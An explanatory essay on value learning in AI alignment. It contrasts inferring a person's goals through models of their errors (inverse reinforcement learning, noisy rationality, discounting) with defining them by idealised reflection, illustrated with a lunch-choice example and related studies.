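# Two ways to define what a person really wants: modelling their errors or specifying ideal conditions for reflection

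## Choices, mistakes and considered preferences

A considered preference is what a person would want after correcting their mistakes or thinking the matter through, as opposed to what they actually choose. The distinction matters in artificial intelligence because designing a machine to act on someone's behalf requires a definition of what that person wants, and the easiest evidence to collect, the person's own behaviour, includes their mistakes. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, have worked on two kinds of definition. The error-model approach infers a person's goal from their behaviour, using a model of how they make decisions that includes the mistakes they regularly make. The ideal-reflection approach defines what a person wants as what they would conclude under specified good conditions for thinking, such as more time or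 better information.

In an invented case, a woman buys her lunch from the same shop every working day. When she decides at the shop door, she chooses a doughnut over a salad 8 times in 10. When she orders a day ahead, she chooses the doughnut once in 10. The prices and the two items stay the same. What does she want for lunch?

If every choice shows what she prefers, she prefers the doughnut at the door and the salad the day before, and someone has to decide which moment counts before a machine can buy her lunch. Pooling the choices doesn't settle this, because the result depends on how often she remembers to order early. Ten choices in each setting give 9 doughnuts and 11 salads, but thirty at the door and ten the day before give 25 doughnuts and 15 salads. Random slips don't explain the difference either. Someone who prefers salad and slips at random should still choose it more than half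 the time in both settings, and someone who prefers doughnuts should mostly choose doughnuts in both, but she mostly chooses doughnuts at the door and salad the day before.

Real people show the same pattern. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam to choose a free snack to eat a week later. The options were healthy (an apple or a banana) or unhealthy (a chocolate bar, crisps or nuts). A week later, the experimenters let everyone choose again, this time for a snack to eat right away, and people took far more of the unhealthy ones. Such a reversal is called dynamic inconsistency, meaning that preferences shift predictably with the delay between choosing and consuming. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, found substantial dynamic inconsistency in two home grocery delivery programmes.

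The Amsterdam results make it awkward to call the day-ahead order the real preference and the doorstep doughnut a lapse, because people's hunger at the time also affected what they chose in advance. Some people made their advance choice late in the afternoon, when most of them were hungry, and others made it straight after lunch. The hungry ones picked more unhealthy snacks for the following week.

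The grocery study offers a different kind of evidence, because Sadoff and colleagues let shoppers bind themselves to their advance choices. About half did so, presumably to guard against switching later. It is less clear why the other half declined. People who switched more were less likely to bind themselves, which the researchers take as a sign that those with larger self-control problems are less aware of them. Another possibility is that some people who change their minds at the last minute see nothing wrong with doing so. The study judged how well off people ended up using measures based on advance choices, immediate choices and unambiguous choices.

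### Why a copy is not enough

A policy is a complete rule stating what an agent does in every situation. The woman's policy for lunch is to choose a doughnut with probability 0.8 when she decides at the door and 0.1 when she decides a day ahead. With enough observations, a machine can learn this policy without any assumptions about what she wants, and then act as she would have acted. At the door, it will buy her a doughnut 8 times in 10. That perfectly predicts how often she would buy one herself, but it helps her only by saving her the walk to the shop.

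*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the more serious example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model of this person could predict the next cigarette very well without capturing what the person values. Websites already use people's past behaviour to select the stories and advertisements they see, so the difference between predicting people's choices and serving their interests matters even without advanced machines.

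The gap widens when the machine is supposed to do better than people can. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah (2018) points out that imitation can at best match human performance. He describes ambitious value learning as learning from human behaviour an explicit function that captures what people care about, so that a machine can pursue it more capably than they do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the usual rule of machine learning, that a more accurate model is a better one, fails here. A perfectly accurate model of a person yields a perfect mimic. To improve on the person, the machine needs an account of which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard.

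For narrow tasks the difficulty hardly shows. Christiano grants that people behave nearly rationally when they drive from one place to another, so that a simple account of their errors is good enough, but he doubts that this carries over to designing a city or running a company. (Some researchers accept the restriction and pursue narrow value learning, which asks only what a person wants in the task at hand.)

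Christiano's *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017), a survey of research problems, also uses cities as an example. Engineers could train a system to judge urban plans as well as people do by rewarding it for plans that sound good to people. To train it to judge better than people, they would need another way to test a plan. The obvious one is to build the plan and see how it turns out, which would cost billions of dollars. If they instead rewarded the system ever more strongly for impressing people, society would move towards whatever impresses people.

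Christiano argues that settling for human-level judgment would forgo a great deal of value, and that the arrangement would last only as long as everyone with access to AI agreed to handicap their own systems. The second reason seems stronger, since it holds even for someone willing to forgo that value.

### From behaviour to a goal

Both approaches are attempts to define what a person really wants. Shah treats defining the behaviour people would want from a machine and computing that behaviour as separate tasks. A definition can therefore be useful as a statement of the target even if it assumes unlimited computing power or the ability to ask a human any number of questions.

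The error-model approach needs two more terms. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how much the agent wants it. A planner is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, with whatever errors the agent makes along the way. In short:

policy = planner(reward function)

People do not always pick the action that earns the most reward, as an ideal planner would. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020), for example, models an agent that plans a little, acts, and then plans again, and can therefore fail. Using such a model, an observer can infer what someone was trying to do even from actions that did not achieve it.

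Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way and infers the reward function from the behaviour. It cannot run on behaviour alone. As Christiano notes in his survey, it also requires a starting estimate of which preferences are likely and a model of how a person's behaviour relates to their preferences. The second of these contains the error model, a description of how the person's choices depart from what would best serve their goals. The whole procedure goes as follows:

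1. Record what the person does, and in which situations.
2. Adopt an error model.
3. Find the reward function that, combined with those errors, best accounts for the record.
4. Discard the errors and have the machine pursue the reward function.

A small calculation by Read and van Leeuwen shows how a single goal could lie behind both of the woman's habits. They compare a "virtue" with a "vice", which can stand here for the salad and the doughnut. Suppose the salad is worth 25 to her while she eats it and 200 afterwards, and the doughnut is worth 100 at each stage. Suppose also that she counts immediate benefits in full and halves everything later. At the door she faces:

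- salad: 25 + ½ × 200 = 125
- doughnut: 100 + ½ × 100 = 150

The doughnut wins. A day ahead, all the benefits lie in the future and the halving applies to every one of them:

- salad: ½ × (25 + 200) = 112.5
- doughnut: ½ × (100 + 100) = 100

Now the salad has the larger total, though neither lunch has changed. The four numbers make up the reward function, and the planner halves whatever comes later and picks the larger total. (This planner always chooses the doughnut at the door and never in advance. To choose it 8 times in 10 at the door and 1 time in 10 in advance, it would also need some randomness and adjusted numbers.) Without the halving, the salad is worth 225 and the doughnut 200, so the machine should bring her the salad, even when she is at the door and would most likely reach for the doughnut.

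This calculation goes from goal to choice, but the machine has to work backwards from the two frequencies to the numbers. It concludes that the woman prefers the salad only because someone classed the halving as a mistake. Another modeller could hold that she simply cares more about immediate pleasure, in which case choosing the doughnut at the doorstep is not a mistake. Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is to work out what a person wants from a complete record of how they would behave, and he considers even that wide open.

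### From a person to a verdict

The ideal-reflection approach skips the question of why she takes the doughnut. It begins with an idealisation, the set of changes to a person and their circumstances under which the designer will treat that person's judgment as authoritative. For the woman at the shop the procedure might run like this:

1. Start with her as she is now.
2. State the conditions. She has eaten. She has several days, an accurate account of what each lunch does to her afternoon and her health, and nobody trying to sell her anything.
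3. Ask her what the machine should buy when she is at the door or, since nobody is likely to arrange all this over a sandwich counter, predict what she would say.
4. Have the machine act on the answer.

Christiano describes a more ambitious version in *Implementing our considered judgment*. He imagines spending a few days on a question, free to write programs, run experiments and consult friends, with an oracle that gives him his own considered answer to any related question he thinks of. A very good prediction algorithm then supplies the answers he would have reached, mostly without involving him. The machine uses this process to answer a single question, what it should do, and acts on the answer.

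Specifying a machine's goal in this way, by describing a process that would discover the right values instead of listing them, is called indirect normativity. The EA Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* gives as its example what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which applies the idea to humanity as a whole.

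Her verdict can include exceptions and instructions that a score for each lunch can't express. She might answer "salad, except on Fridays", or tell the machine to ask her at the door and buy whatever she says, because she would rather eat badly than have her lunch managed. The designer doesn't have to sort her past choices into sound ones and lapses, but does have to say which conditions make for good thinking. The choices of hungry office workers in Amsterdam suggest that even the time of day can change what people decide.

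The two procedures can also disagree. Suppose that, given her quiet days and her facts, the woman concludes that she orders salads mainly because her colleagues do, and that the doughnut is the best ten minutes of her working day. The ideal-reflection approach then implies that she really wants the doughnut, while the error model with the halving still implies that she wants the salad. A defender of error models would reply that the model was poor because it treated her impatience as the mistake and missed her conformity, and that a better model would have found the doughnut too. That may be true, but the defender learned which model was better from what she said on reflection. The ideal-reflection approach similarly relies on ideas about error. If she had reached the same conclusion after three days without sleep, most people would want to discount it, and to do so they would need some idea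 of what mistakes tired people make.

### Where the contrast arose

Both approaches resemble older ideas. Since Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s, economists have inferred people's preferences from what they buy, a method called revealed preference. In ethics, ideal observer theories define right and wrong by how a fully informed and impartial spectator would react. Roderick Firth gave a well-known version in 1952.

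In alignment research, Christiano's 2017 survey covers both error models and ideal reflection under the heading of deliberation and amplification, by which he means surpassing human performance without abandoning human preferences. He called the area almost completely empty at the time. He lists three approaches to it, which only partly match the division between error models and ideal reflection.

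His first entry, inverse reinforcement learning in "hard mode", is the error-model approach. It would recover a representation of human preferences, then apply superhuman intelligence to satisfying them. The next, iterated amplification, replaces the individual expert with a group of interacting people or AI systems, in the hope that the group is wiser than its members. It loosely resembles ideal reflection, since both seek better answers by improving the thinking that produces them. But amplification adds more thinkers, while ideal reflection is about what one person would conclude in better circumstances. Christiano also leaves open whether a group would keep its members' preferences, and whether the gain in intelligence would outweigh the effort of coordinating everyone.

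Christiano's extra item, which he calls "IRL for cognition" (IRL being inverse reinforcement learning), is the closest match to ideal reflection. It infers a person's values from the mental steps they take while deliberating, whereas IRL usually infers them from outward actions. Those values then guide a longer deliberation about what the person would do with more time to think or more powerful tools for thinking. Christiano regards this as something like a blend of the other two. For the woman at the shop, it would mean studying how she weighs up her lunch on the days when she does stop to think, and then continuing that process for longer than she ever has.

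## How goals are inferred with a model of human error

The record of the woman's lunches shows her choices, but not the reward function and the errors that combined to produce them. To recover the reward function, an observer has to guess at both and check the guesses against the record. The usual tool is Bayesian inference, which starts from a set of hypotheses and moves probability towards those that made the evidence likely. Here each hypothesis is a pair, made up of one reward function and one error model. The inference goes as follows:

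1. List candidate reward functions, such as "the doughnut is much better than the salad" or "the two are about equal". Give each a prior probability, meaning its plausibility before anyone looks at the choices.
2. List candidate error models, such as "she slips at random" or "she overweights whatever is immediate", and give each of these a prior too.
3. For every pair, calculate how probable it makes the choices she actually made. This is the pair's likelihood.
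4. Multiply each pair's likelihood by its prior, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. To learn about the goal alone, add together the probabilities of all the pairs that share a reward function.

With R for the reward function and E for the error model, steps 3 and 4 amount to Bayes' rule:

P(R, E | choices) ∝ P(choices | R, E) × P(R, E)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Most of the difficulty is in step 3, which requires an error model precise enough to give every possible choice a probability.

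### Noisy rationality

The most common error model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with random errors. If V(a) is the value of option a to the person, the probability that they choose it is:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / [the sum of exp(β × V(b)) over every available option b]

With only two options this becomes:

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(a) − V(b))))

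The number β is the rationality parameter. Suppose one lunch is better than the other by 1. If β is 0, the person picks the better lunch half the time. If β is 1, they pick it 73% of the time, and if β is 5, more than 99% of the time. Larger differences also make errors rarer. With β at 1, the person picks the better lunch only 52% of the time if the difference is 0.1, but almost always if it is 5.

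β and the values appear only as a product, so a person's choices determine only that product. Doubling every value and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Modellers often set β to 1 and read the values in whatever units result.

When one action leads to another, V(a) is the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows if the person goes on to act well.

Economists reached the same formula from different assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of econometrics that also infers preferences from sequences of choices. In the econometric version, people always pick their best option, but they know things about the situation that the observer doesn't, so their choices look random to the observer. Under one standard assumption about these hidden influences, this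 model predicts the same percentages as noisy rationality. So if the woman orders a doughnut in advance one time in ten, the formula fits equally well whether she made a mistake or had a reason that nobody recorded.

The formula handles repeated mistakes poorly. Rohin Shah explained on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that a noisily rational model can account for a systematic mistake only as chance, like a coin that happens to land on tails every time. The model is far more likely to treat the mistake as something the person wanted. Shah still mostly agreed that the formula is a reasonable default. He said the main requirement is that a model give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one.

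### The doughnut example

We can take ten choices the woman made at the door and ten she made a day ahead. If we set the salad's value to 0, the doughnut's value is how much better or worse it is than the salad.

Noisy rationality with β at 1 does not account for when she orders, so a single value for the doughnut must fit all 20 choices. She chose 9 doughnuts and 11 salads, so the best-fitting value is ln(9/11), or about −0.20. With that value, she is close to indifferent and should choose a doughnut 45% of the time in both settings. She actually chose one 80% of the time at the door and 10% of the time a day ahead.

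Adding hyperbolic discounting to the model means that an outcome worth V counts for only V/(1 + kt) when it is t days away. If k is 1 per day, today's outcomes count in full, tomorrow's count for a half and the next day's for a third. The drop is steepest at the start, which allows a preference to reverse. If she instead discounted by the same fraction every day, ordering a day earlier would shrink the doughnut's good and bad effects by the same factor, so whichever was larger at the door would also be larger the day before.

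Suppose the doughnut gives pleasure p while she eats it and does c worth of harm to her health a day later. Its value to her, as she sees it when choosing, is:

- at the door: p − c/2
- a day ahead: p/2 − c/3

She still makes random errors, with β at 1. For her to choose the doughnut 8 times in 10 at the door, its value there must be ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. For her to choose it 1 time in 10 a day ahead, its value then must be ln(0.1/0.9), about −2.20. Solving the two equations gives a pleasure of about 18.7 and a downside of about 34.7. Without the discounting, the doughnut is worth 18.7 − 34.7, or about −16, which is far less than the salad.

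The table compares this explanation with three versions of plain noisy rationality.

| Error model | Doughnut's undiscounted value | Doughnuts predicted at the door | Doughnuts predicted a day ahead | Probability of these 20 choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy rationality | 1.39 | 80% | 80% | 1 in 364 million |
| Noisy rationality | −0.20 | 45% | 45% | 1 in 950,000 |
| Noisy rationality | −2.20 | 10% | 10% | 1 in 3.2 billion |
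| Noisy rationality with hyperbolic discounting | −16 | 80% | 10% | 1 in 3,800 |

If all four explanations start out equally plausible, Bayes' rule gives the discounting explanation a probability of more than 99%. An observer who initially gave it only 1%, and split the rest equally among the other three, would still end up giving it 88%.

That is less impressive than it looks, because the pleasure and the cost were two free numbers chosen to match two frequencies. A fair test would spread the prior over all the pleasures and costs she might have had, and most of those predict her choices badly. The figure of −16 is also fragile, since one more doughnut among the ten advance orders would have changed it to about −11, and it depends on k, which nobody measured. Taken literally, it implies that without the discounting she would choose a doughnut about once in 8.5 million lunches, which is a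 stronger preference for salad than most people have.

### Biased agents and human judges

Evans and colleagues applied this kind of inference to simulated agents that walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. Each agent has a set of utilities (the reward function), beliefs about which restaurants are open, a level of random noise and possibly a hyperbolic discount rate. The researchers gave every component a uniform prior within fixed limits and computed the probability of each combination given the agent's route.

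A discounting agent also has to predict its own future choices, which it can do in two ways. A "naive" agent assumes that its future self will weigh things as it does now. Alice, who is naive, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A "sophisticated" agent predicts its own lapses. Beth, who is sophisticated, has similar tastes but takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop. The grocery shoppers who bound themselves to their advance orders were behaving rather like Beth.

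Alice's route makes no sense if she simply prefers doughnuts, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. According to the model, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have headed for it, but not so much more that she could have walked past the shop.

False beliefs make goals harder to infer. If a noodle shop near Beth's route is closed and she may not know it, she might have gone that way because she wanted noodles rather than to avoid temptation. The model assigns a probability to each explanation.

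To find out whether these inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues compared them with the judgments of people looking at the same routes:

- In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent choose the café on two earlier occasions rated explanations of a new route. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's route and to avoiding it for Beth's.
- In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations, without the earlier evidence and without knowing what the agent believed. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each route. Both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above naive or sophisticated planning, because the planning explanations work only for a narrow range of utilities. (The discounting explanation of the woman's lunches has the same weakness.)
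- In the last, 50 people saw an agent go to a doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 59% that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. A model without time inconsistency concluded that the agent preferred doughnuts.

The last result bears most directly on considered preferences, because it concerns an agent who prefers the option it chose less often. But it is weak evidence, since the margin of error on the 54% was 7 points either way, a range that includes an even split. More generally, agreement with human judges shows that the model captures how people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour, and those explanations could be wrong. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for further work.

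Beth's detour also shows that errors can help an observer. Someone with no self-control problem would have taken the short route and revealed nothing about how tempting doughnuts are. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a simpler case, in which an agent stands near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward it prefers, so the observer learns nothing about its preference. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so the observer can infer which one it wants, but only if the observer knows that the agent is over-optimistic.

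### Learning the errors from data

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which errors their agents could make. Nobody has a full list of the errors real people make, and it is easy to assume the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline anyway. The student probably misjudged how long the work would take. A machine that instead attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

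Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such guesses by learning the errors along with the goal. They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner until it reproduced the observed behaviour, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards.

Letting both vary freely doesn't work, however much data there is, because a perfect planner pursuing a goal behaves exactly like a perfectly bad planner pursuing the opposite goal. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations, and combined this with one of two further assumptions:

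- **Known rewards.** The observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. The network learns the person's planning errors from those tasks, and the researchers then hold the planner fixed and infer the rewards in the others.
- **Near-optimal planning.** The person plans fairly well. The network first learns to imitate simulated agents that plan perfectly, and then the planner and the rewards change together to fit the person's behaviour.

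Shah told Filan that the known-rewards version is unrealistic but useful for building intuition. Filan suggested that it may be less unrealistic than it seems, because economists sometimes pay participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who wants them, because they double the chance of winning.

The tests used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. The "people" were 12 simulated agents. One planned perfectly, and five had a bias: naive discounting, sophisticated discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence or underconfidence. The other six were noisy versions of these. For each method, a perfect planner then pursued the inferred rewards, and the score was the share of the maximum true reward that it collected. Averaged over all the agents, the scores were:

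| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, assuming near-optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, using some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and rewards with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the errors gained roughly 7 to 10 percentage points over assuming noisy rationality. The researchers were cautious about this result because their network was a poor planner. When the observed agent planned perfectly, the score was 98.1% with an exact planning algorithm and about 87% with a learned planner. They concluded that the loss from using a network is much larger than the gain from learning the errors.

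Their detailed results complicate that conclusion. The exact algorithm, which assumed near-perfect planning, still did well on most of the biased agents. On the naive discounter, for example, it scored 96.1%, against 91.1% for the learned planner with known rewards. But it scored only 8.7% on an agent whose only fault was random noise, and its average over all 12 agents was 71.9%, well below both learning methods. An exact planner therefore beats a learned one only when its model of human error is close enough to correct. All of these agents were simulated, and nobody knows in advance how wrong a model of a real person will be.

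The version with neither assumption recovered almost nothing of the true rewards, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and left the rewards in place, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that assumed near-optimal planning. A planner and a reward function can each be badly wrong and still predict behaviour accurately together.

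### Errors from limited thinking

An error model can also start from the limits on a person's thinking and derive the mistakes from them. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in which an agent plans a little, acts and plans again. Each time the agent plans, a random search budget limits how many possible situations it examines before settling on a partial plan. A rough estimate of the distance to the goal guides the search, but it can mislead the agent, for instance by ignoring locked doors. The agent may also confuse its goal with a similar one, or carry out an action it never planned.

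In one experiment, 18 people watched an agent try to reach one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opened only one door. In one sequence, the agent used a key on the first door on the way to the red gem before collecting the two more keys it needed, and then got stuck at the next door. The observers inferred that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although it could no longer reach that gem. The model with limited planning made the same inference. In the noisy-rationality model, the probability of the red gem fell at that moment and that of the yellow gem rose, because only the yellow gem could be reached without a key.

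In another experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When one agent built "paer", the observers and the full model inferred that it had misspelled "pear". The noisy-rationality model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Across all the sequences, the correlation between the full model's estimates and people's judgments was 0.87 in the gem experiment and 0.86 in the word experiment.

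Noisy rationality did as well or slightly better when the agent's only mistakes were in carrying out its actions, and it handled planning mistakes well if they took one or two moves to undo. It failed when a mistake took the agent far off course. It is also an odd description of how people think, since it requires them to know the value of every possible state. Alanqary and colleagues point out that eight blocks have about 400,000 feasible arrangements.

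These results come from easier problems than inferring a person's values. The observer chose among three gems or five words, whereas someone inferring a reward function may not know which possibilities to consider. But the participants earned more money the more probability they gave to the true goal, so they had a reason to judge accurately.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models errors as the result of limited attention. Each simulated driver picks a few objects on the road to think about and plans perfectly as though nothing else existed. A driver may also be inclined to overlook certain things, such as ice. Using 125 drives by each of 1,000 such drivers, the researchers recovered the biases about ice and traffic cones fairly well, but those about parked cars less reliably. Hitting a parked car carries such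 a large penalty that nearly every driver thinks about parked cars, whatever their bias.

They also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who overlooks ice by assuming that the driver likes it. It couldn't, even with an adjustable bonus for driving on ice and adjustable noise. The best fit was a driver who sometimes missed the destination altogether and mostly used one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often. So a poor fit can sometimes show that the error model is wrong. But Banerjee and colleagues gave their method the true reward function and used it to infer only the errors. They left inferring both together and testing the method on human drivers for later.

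### Models trained on human choices

Researchers can now also predict human decisions without writing down a theory of them. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model. On average (a geometric mean), Centaur gave about 64% probability to the response a person actually made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models.

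Centaur predicts people's choices but doesn't recover their goals. It is trained to give high probability to a person's next response, whether wise or foolish, and it contains no separate reward function for a machine to pursue. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on the same data and concluded that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". A perfect version of Centaur would at most supply the complete record of a person's behaviour that Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" starts from.

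Oh and Gobet see a narrower use for these models, which is to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. If an explicit error model predicts choices much worse than Centaur does, it is missing some regularity in how people choose, and researchers can look for that regularity in the cases where the gap is largest. They cite earlier work in which a neural network trained on about 13,000 risky choice problems picked up patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed. The estimate is reliable only for experiments similar to those used in training. On 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 trained models did better than the best language model not trained on human choices.

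*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers. The model usually relies on the noisy-rationality formula, with the same β for everyone. Horter and colleagues instead used a language model to estimate how likely it was that a cognitive bias had influenced each comparison, and lowered β for the suspect ones so that they counted for less.

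In the main test, three-quarters of the comparisons favoured the biased answer. A chatbot trained with a fixed β then gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for one trained with the adjusted β and 42.4% for the same model without either kind of training. The gains were concentrated in the biases that the language model detected well, and were at most one percentage point for the four it could barely detect.

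The experiment used simulated biased comparisons on questions with known right answers, so it shows that the method can recover correct answers from bad labels. In cases like the lunch question, where there is no known right answer, the language model would have to determine which of a person's preferences to treat as unreliable, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

### What the approach has going for it

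Researchers can test the error-model approach now. As Shah and colleagues did, they can give a simulated person a goal and a bias, hide the goal from the inference method, and measure how much of it the method recovers. If the method fails, they have a score they can try to improve.

The approach can also learn from people's everyday behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. As far as they know, this is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Christiano's point about driving implies that it is also close to the best case for the method.

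The largest promised benefit is that a machine with the right reward function could find actions that no human would think of. Rawat and Rust point to chess, where programs that play against themselves have surpassed every human player. Those programs didn't have to infer their goal, though, because the rules define winning. A study of the Danish car market is a closer example. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there was little past evidence for predicting the effects of a lower tax. Economists inferred buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and then simulated alternatives. They found that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most Danes better off, increase revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Their method treats car buyers as rational apart from random shocks. If buyers give too little thought to what they will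 spend on petrol years later, the model would treat that neglect as a preference, and the estimate of who gains would be wrong.

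## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from wants

More data about Danish car buyers would not show whether they overlook the cost of petrol or simply care less about it than about the price of the car. Christiano's easy goal inference problem isolates this difficulty by removing the practical ones. A machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Its task, as Christiano puts it in Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. (Arbital is a website that hosts a copy of his post.)

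The machine can predict what the person will do by looking it up in the table, but perfect prediction only lets it copy the person. Any improvement on the person's choices has to come from the error model. If the table has the woman buying a doughnut at the shop door, the machine will bring her something else only if the error model counts the doughnut as a mistake. If the model misses one of her mistakes, the machine will repeat it as though she wanted it, and if the model wrongly counts something as a mistake, the machine will take away something she wanted.

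Christiano is pessimistic about writing such a model because he doubts that describing all the ways people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour in full. Ordinary machine learning doesn't help, because it needs a score to improve. Predictions can be scored for accuracy, but the table of someone's decisions provides no way to score a division of those decisions into good and bad parts. Researchers could ask what the human brain is optimising, but the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not the goal they are looking for. He thinks cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

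### Any goal fits any behaviour

Christiano gives reasons to expect that separating a person's mistakes from their wants will be hard. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that it cannot be done from behaviour alone.

They treat a person as a planner-reward pair, written (p, R). A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that goal and that way of planning would behave exactly as the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would teach it nothing. Their theorem is:

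For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

That is the whole proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial. Someone could claim that the woman wants only salad, or only doughnuts, or to go hungry. Each claim fits her record if her planner ignores what she wants and produces her usual lunches anyway. Her choices can't rule out this account, ridiculous as it is, because it predicts every one of them.

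Behaviour can leave goals ambiguous even when the person is rational, a problem that Rawat and Rust describe as shared by economics and machine learning. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which option is best. Observers can remove more of it by watching a perfect planner in enough different environments. Neither point helps when an agent's errors are unknown, because a planner that ignores its goal can fit the agent's behaviour in every environment.

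A simplified version of the lunches shows what the strange pairs look like. Suppose the woman always buys a doughnut at the door and always orders a salad a day ahead. Her policy then covers two states, with one action in each. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any such policy:

| Planner | Reward for her usual choice | Reward for the other lunch | What a machine pursuing the reward would buy |
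| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent: follows her policy whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either lunch, since both are worth the same |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | A doughnut at the door, a salad a day ahead |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | A salad at the door, a doughnut a day ahead |

The anti-greedy pair reverses both the reward function and the planner of the greedy pair, so the behaviour stays the same. She never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, but she makes one at every lunch under the anti-greedy pair.

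The earlier calculation gives a more sensible pair. The salad is worth 225 to her and the doughnut 200, but she halves the value of whatever comes later, so she buys the doughnut at the door and orders the salad in advance. A machine that acted on this pair would always bring her the salad. All four pairs fit her behaviour perfectly, but each would lead the machine to do something different.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the Bayesian procedure needs its prior over error models. Without it, nobody can calculate how likely her choices would be if she preferred salad, because that depends on how she turns preferences into choices. They see this as a case of David Hume's claim that facts never establish what ought to be the case without some further assumption.

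### How much a wrong guess could cost

Armstrong and Mindermann rule out a good, safe compromise for a machine that doesn't know what someone wants. They use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a 2017 paper by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues about machines that receive false information about their rewards. In one of the paper's examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If any reading could be false, the robot can't determine whether the shower is bad and the sensor is wrong, or the shower is good and the reward for baking cakes is the false one.

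The theorem shows that, in the worst case, every policy has at least half the regret of the worst possible policy. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would.

Suppose a machine buys someone ten lunches and has to allow for two possibilities: each salad is worth 1 and each doughnut 0, or the reverse. If it buys k salads, its regret is 10 − k in the first case and k in the second. These add up to 10, so one of them must be at least 5. The worst possible policy, such as buying ten doughnuts for someone who wants salads, has a regret of 10. The machine keeps its worst-case regret lowest by buying five of each, which guarantees that half the lunches are wrong.

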